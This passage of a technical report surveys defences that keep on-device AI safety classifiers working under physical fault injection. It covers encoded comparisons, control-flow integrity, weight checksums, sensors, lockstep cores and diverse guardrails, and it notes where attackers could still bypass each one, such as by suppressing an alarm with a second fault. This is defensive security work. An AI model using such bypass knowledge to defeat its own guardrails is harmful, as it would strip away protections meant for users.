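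For the harm check, suppose the program stores scores in hundredths, so that 0.9 becomes 90 and the limit of 0.5 becomes 50. With the paper's constants, the comparison looks like this:

```
A = 63,877     C = 29,982
encoded score = 90 × A = 5,748,930
encoded limit = 50 × A = 3,193,850
result = (encoded limit - encoded score + C) mod A
```

"Mod A" means the remainder after division by A. If the score is at or below the limit, the difference is a multiple of A and leaves no remainder, so the result is C, or 29,982. If the score is above the limit, the difference is negative, and the processor treats it as a positive 32-bit value, which in effect adds 2³². Since 2³² leaves a remainder of 5,570, the result is 29,982 + 5,570 = 35,552.

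The harmful answer therefore gives 35,552, while a harmless one that scores 0.2 gives 29,982. These two results differ in 15 bits. If a fault flips the last bit of the encoded score, the result becomes 35,551, which stands for neither verdict.

The program must then use the result in a way that a fault cannot easily skip. Control-flow integrity (CFI) is one way to do this. The program keeps a running value, called its state, which each part of the program changes in its own way. A wrong state shows that the program took a wrong path. Ordinary CFI can't protect the harm check's branch, because the blocking code and the display code are both legal destinations. The 2018 paper addresses this by mixing the result of the comparison into the state.

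The invented numbers below show the principle, with simple addition in place of the updates that real schemes use.

| Point in the program | State |
|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 |
| After scoring the answer (adds 7) | 1,007 |
| After comparing (adds 11) | 1,018 |
| After adding the result for a harmless answer | 31,000 |
| After adding the result for a harmful answer | 36,570 |

The display code requires a state of 31,000. If a fault skips the branch and the program reaches the display code with the harmful answer, the state is 36,570 and the device stops. If the program skips the scoring step, the state is 7 too low and the device also stops. A plain doubled check, by contrast, can permit the answer when the program skips a step.

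In the 2018 design, the code detects up to five wrong bits in one word. In simulations with errors spread over the whole comparison, it detected up to three wrong bits. With four, 0.0002% of cases turned one verdict into the other. These results are encouraging evidence about several faults in one run, but the study did not inject faults into a physical chip.

The encoding also doesn't protect the classifier, because the program applies it only after the classifier has produced a score. If a fault in the network's arithmetic has already turned 0.9 into 0.1, the program encodes 10 instead of 90, and the check works as designed but approves the wrong score. *SNIFF* (2020) notes that software encoding relies on lookup tables, so it doesn't directly suit networks that use real numbers, though it can work for fixed-point ones. Extending the protection to the classifier would therefore be easier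 with integer weights.

### What control-flow protection costs

Most phones use ARM processors. *FIPAC* (Schilling, Nasahl and Mangard, 2021) describes a CFI scheme for recent ARM chips that needs no new hardware. It uses pointer authentication, a built-in ARM feature that computes short cryptographic codes, to update the state with a secret key, so an attacker who can read the entire program still can't calculate the right state. The scheme links whole blocks of instructions, so it misses an instruction skipped inside a block. It also doesn't protect the data on which a branch depends, and its designers recommend combining it with a method that does.

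A state check still ends in a test, which a fault might also skip. Nasahl and Mangard (2023), in *SCRAMBLE-CFI*, avoid a separate test by encrypting each function with its own setting. They built the scheme for OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. Before calling a function, the program selects the setting that decrypts it. If a fault sends the processor straight to the display function, the wrong setting is active, so the instructions decrypt to nonsense and the chip very probably raises an error. But the scheme doesn't prevent a branch from going the wrong way or a jump within the same function, so a guardrail would still need the encoded comparison.

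The table shows the published overheads. The first three rows exclude the overhead of the CFI scheme itself. "Six copies" means repeating the branch six times to get roughly comparable resistance to bit errors.

| Protection | Program measured | Extra running time | Extra size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded comparison | One comparison | 215% | 617% of code |
| Six copies of the branch | One comparison | 355% | 967% of code |
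| Encoded comparison | Secure boot program | Under 0.1% | 2.4% of code |
| FIPAC | Large standard benchmarks | 35% to 105% | 54% to 97% of code |
| SCRAMBLE-CFI | Embedded benchmarks | 7.02% | Under 3.97% of chip area |

The large percentage overheads for one comparison amount to only 43 extra clock cycles. In the secure boot program, cryptography takes almost all the time, so protecting the few decisive branches adds almost nothing to the total. A guardrail also runs a long calculation followed by a short decision. Protecting only the decision should therefore add little overhead on a phone, whereas applying FIPAC to a whole application could double its running time. None of these schemes covers arithmetic on a separate neural accelerator.

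*EC-CFI* (2023) also points out that a diverted program may run sensitive code before the next state check detects the diversion. If a device displays a model's answer as it is generated, a check at the end comes too late, so the device has to verify the state before it shows each piece of text.

### Damaged weights and altered memory

None of this helps when both rounds use the same damaged weights. The simplest remedy is an integrity check, in which the device computes a short number, or checksum, from the weights and compares it with a value stored earlier. *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* (Maji, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares several forms. A parity bit adds little overhead but misses any even number of flipped bits. A cryptographic checksum for the whole model takes almost no space and catches nearly any change, but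 a mismatch doesn't show where the damage is, so the device has to reload the entire model. Separate checksums for smaller blocks of weights narrow down the location but take more memory. One 64-bit checksum for every 64 eight-bit weights adds 12.5%, or 250 megabytes for a 2-gigabyte model.

When a device runs a checksum matters as much as which type it uses. Because faults can damage weights during loading or afterwards, as on the Jetson boards and the Compute Stick, the device has to check the copy in working memory, ideally before each verdict. If a phone could process 2 gigabytes a second, checking would take one second for a 2-gigabyte language model but only a tenth of a second for a 200-megabyte safety classifier. A maker could therefore have the phone check the classifier before every verdict and the language model less often.

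Authentication detects altered data by adding a code that depends on both the data and a secret key, so that altered data no longer matches its code. Encryption alone doesn't detect changes. The memory on Horvath and colleagues' boards is encrypted but not authenticated, which is why the boards went on computing with scrambled data after a pulse.

Maji and colleagues used that scrambling to detect tampering. Their neural-network accelerator chip, which they tested on thumbprint recognition, uses the last bit of each weight as a parity bit and then encrypts the weights in blocks of 64. An altered block decrypts to nonsense, so each of its 64 weights has an even chance of passing its parity test. The chance that all of them pass is 1 in 2⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. The weights take up no extra memory apart from a little padding, and the network lost almost no accuracy.

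The same cipher works as a fault sensor while the network runs. A pulse strong enough to disturb the arithmetic will probably disturb the cipher too, and a parity circuit then signals the error. The researchers made 100,000 attempts to inject faults into each of the weights, the inputs and the calculations, and report that the chip detected every error. The protection added 5.9% to the chip's area and 37% to the energy used per operation.

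This is the strongest physical result for protecting a neural network's weights, and it covers both transient and persistent errors. But the tests used a 4-millimetre magnetic coil, and a narrower laser spot might disturb the arithmetic without disturbing the cipher. The researchers report no test in which an attacker also tried to suppress the error signal. With the 4-bit weights common on phones, giving up one bit would probably reduce accuracy much more than it does with 8-bit weights.

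Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word of data. A common form adds 8 bits to every 64 and can correct one wrong bit or detect two, which is enough for most accidental errors. With three or more wrong bits, it may miss the error or flip a bit that was correct. The magnetic pulses in the memory tests by Breier, Kučerák and Hou corrupted an average of about four to five bits in every 64. Spreading neighbouring data across the memory would help, but ordinary error correction is unlikely to repair damage on that scale.

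Uhle, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Coil-Based Detection and Concurrent Error Correction Against EMFI*, built a cryptographic chip that corrects errors in its own calculations, then tested it with magnetic pulses. Contrary to the theory behind the design, the extra circuits made it more susceptible to faults. This result concerns correction inside a calculation, so it isn't an argument against error-correcting memory, but it is a good reason to test any such protection on a finished chip.

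Memory checks also cover only the data in memory, not the copies the processor works from. *Electromagnetic fault injection against a System-on-Chip, toward new micro-architectural fault models* (Trouchkine, Bukasa and colleagues, 2019) found that, on a system-on-chip much more complex than a microcontroller, magnetic pulses could separately disturb the caches, which hold recently used data close to the processor, and the unit that translates memory addresses. Weights that are correct in memory can therefore be wrong by the time the processor uses them. Running the classifier again may reveal the error if only one round reads the bad copy, but if both rounds read it from the same cache, neither the second round nor the memory check will reveal it.

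### Sensors for voltage and magnetic pulses

A sensor detects the disturbance instead of its effects, so it can protect a network without changing the network's program. Many voltage and clock detectors contain a deliberately slow circuit that fails to keep up when the timing rule is broken, which triggers an alarm. *Who Watches the Watchers*, by Askeland, Nikova and Nikov, reports that Intel has included such a detector in its Core processors since the 12th generation. The paper's FPGA tests showed that three published designs of this type can miss some single and double clock glitches.

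Detecting magnetic pulses requires other sensors, because the pulses can act on a region that a voltage detector doesn't cover, as some of the attacks on the RP2350 showed. Uhle and colleagues put coils of several sizes into their chip. A magnetic pulse drives a current through such a coil just as it does through the chip's wiring, and the coils were an effective and lightweight way to detect attempted attacks. The results therefore favoured detecting the pulse over correcting the errors it caused.

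A sensor is useful for a guardrail mainly because it can detect the pulse that damages the weights, which a second round would miss. It can't detect damage done earlier or while it was off. The device also has to act on the alarm, for example by reloading the weights and discarding the answer. If it does so through a single unprotected branch, an attacker can target that branch too.

### Lockstep processors

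Repeating instructions in software may not be enough on phone processors, which run several instructions at once and often out of order. *Studying EM Pulse Effects on Superscalar Microarchitectures at ISA Level* (2019) tested such a processor with electromagnetic pulses and found correlated faults that seem to evade defences based on repetition. It calls for defences in hardware, either alone or combined with software.

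Lockstep is the best-known hardware version of a doubled check. Two processor cores run the same program, and a circuit compares their outputs. If both cores were in the same state, one disturbance could cause the same error in each, and the comparison would miss it. *SafeLS* (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) explains that designers avoid such common-cause faults by running one core slightly behind the other. A single disturbance then hits the cores at different points in the program and should cause different errors. OpenTitan can use this arrangement. Nasahl and Mangard describe it as strong protection for the processor's pipeline, but it more than doubles the processor's area.

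Physical tests of lockstep have had mixed results. Intel tested lockstep on its Xeon 6 server processors with a laser and found that it dealt with up to 100% of the errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But according to InfoconDB's summary of the talk *Automotive microcontrollers. Safety != Security*, researchers examined car chips with the highest safety rating, most of which rely on lockstep, and found that it did not prevent fault injection. This may be because lockstep covers only the cores, and a fault elsewhere on the chip can be just as useful to an attacker.

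Antmicro's *Dual-core Lockstep in VeeR EL2* (2026) illustrates this limit. In this open processor design, the second core cannot read memory and receives only a delayed copy of the data the main core received. Lockstep therefore doesn't detect weights that are already wrong in memory. It also wouldn't cover a classifier that runs on a separate accelerator.

The comparing circuit is also vulnerable to an attacker who can cause two faults. *SYNFI* (2022), a software tool for analysing chip designs before manufacture, examined the lockstep mode of OpenTitan. When one core already had a wrong address, the circuit raised an alarm, but one further fault could suppress it. A fuller analysis, CEA-List's *Analyzing robustness of secure systems against fault injection attacks in processor microarchitecture*, reports a proof that a secure processor withstands one injected fault. The proof followed a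 finding that the only weakness was not exploitable in the first 2,500 instructions of OpenTitan's boot code. Like Moro and colleagues' proof for repeated instructions, it covers an attacker who can cause only one fault.

### Guardrails that are not copies

Two different safety classifiers have fewer weaknesses in common than two identical rounds. If they have separate weights in separate memory, damage to one set of weights leaves the other intact. If one runs on the main processor and the other on the neural accelerator, a fault that works on the first is less likely to work on the second. The aim is to reduce q in the earlier formula, the chance of beating round 2 after beating round 1, for both persistent and transient faults.

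The two classifiers would still share the text they judge, the power supply and the code that displays the answer.

Two different classifiers, unlike two copies of the same one, will sometimes disagree about harmless text even on a chip with no fault. If each wrongly blocks 2% of harmless answers and the device requires both to approve, the device could block up to 4%. It also can't treat every disagreement as an attack, so it would need another way to detect faults, such as scoring a known sample text.

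A second guardrail is most independent when the attacker can't physically reach it. A remote server can check the model's answers beyond the reach of whoever holds the device, but this sacrifices privacy and offline use. In a robot, a small separate controller could limit speed and force, regardless of what the model requests. No published experiment appears to have tested two different guardrails for a language model under physical faults, so the argument for using them is based on reasoning about what they share.

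### Coverage and cost

How many of these measures a device gets will depend on cost. According to *Researchers Highlight Vulnerabilities and Security Concerns in Current Approaches to TinyML*, researchers found the most robust defences too expensive for very small machine-learning devices. But Fraunhofer AISEC's *Secure Design for the Internet of Things* says that software measures on microcontrollers can prevent most of the relevant hardware attacks or make them much harder. On a phone, software can protect the final decision and verify the weights, but the chip's maker has to provide sensors, lockstep and authenticated memory.

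Few of the measures have been tested against an attacker who causes several faults. Saß and colleagues observe that defences typically address single faults, and *ARMORY* notes that researchers mostly evaluate a defence against the one class of fault it was designed for. Saß and colleagues propose random delays, which can make coordinated faults harder to time but do not protect against damaged weights. *Fault Injections in System Design and Verification* (Güneysu, 2025) lists design principles "beyond duplication" among the field's open research questions.

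| Measure | A single skipped instruction | Coordinated faults | Persistent faults in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, loop check and repeated decision | Should detect most skips in the decision | Stopped one two-fault voltage attack on one microcontroller | No protection |
| Encoded comparison with CFI | Detects skips in the comparison and branch | Simulated bit errors only | No protection |
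| CFI alone | Depends on the scheme, and misses a wrong choice between legal paths | No physical test among these schemes | No protection |
| Authenticated or checksummed weights | No protection for the decision | No test that also attacked the checker | Detects damage if the check follows loading and precedes use |
| Error-correcting memory | No protection for the decision | Can fail when several bits in a word are wrong | Repairs small errors only |
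| Encryption without authentication | No protection | No protection | Does not reveal damage |
| Voltage and magnetic sensors | Can detect the disturbance that causes the skip | Some detector designs missed double clock glitches | Can detect the pulse, but not existing damage |
| Lockstep cores | Detects a skip in one core | Analysis found that a second fault could suppress the alarm | No protection if both cores receive the same data |
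| Two different guardrails | The other guardrail can still block | Untested | Should help if weights and memory are separate, but untested |
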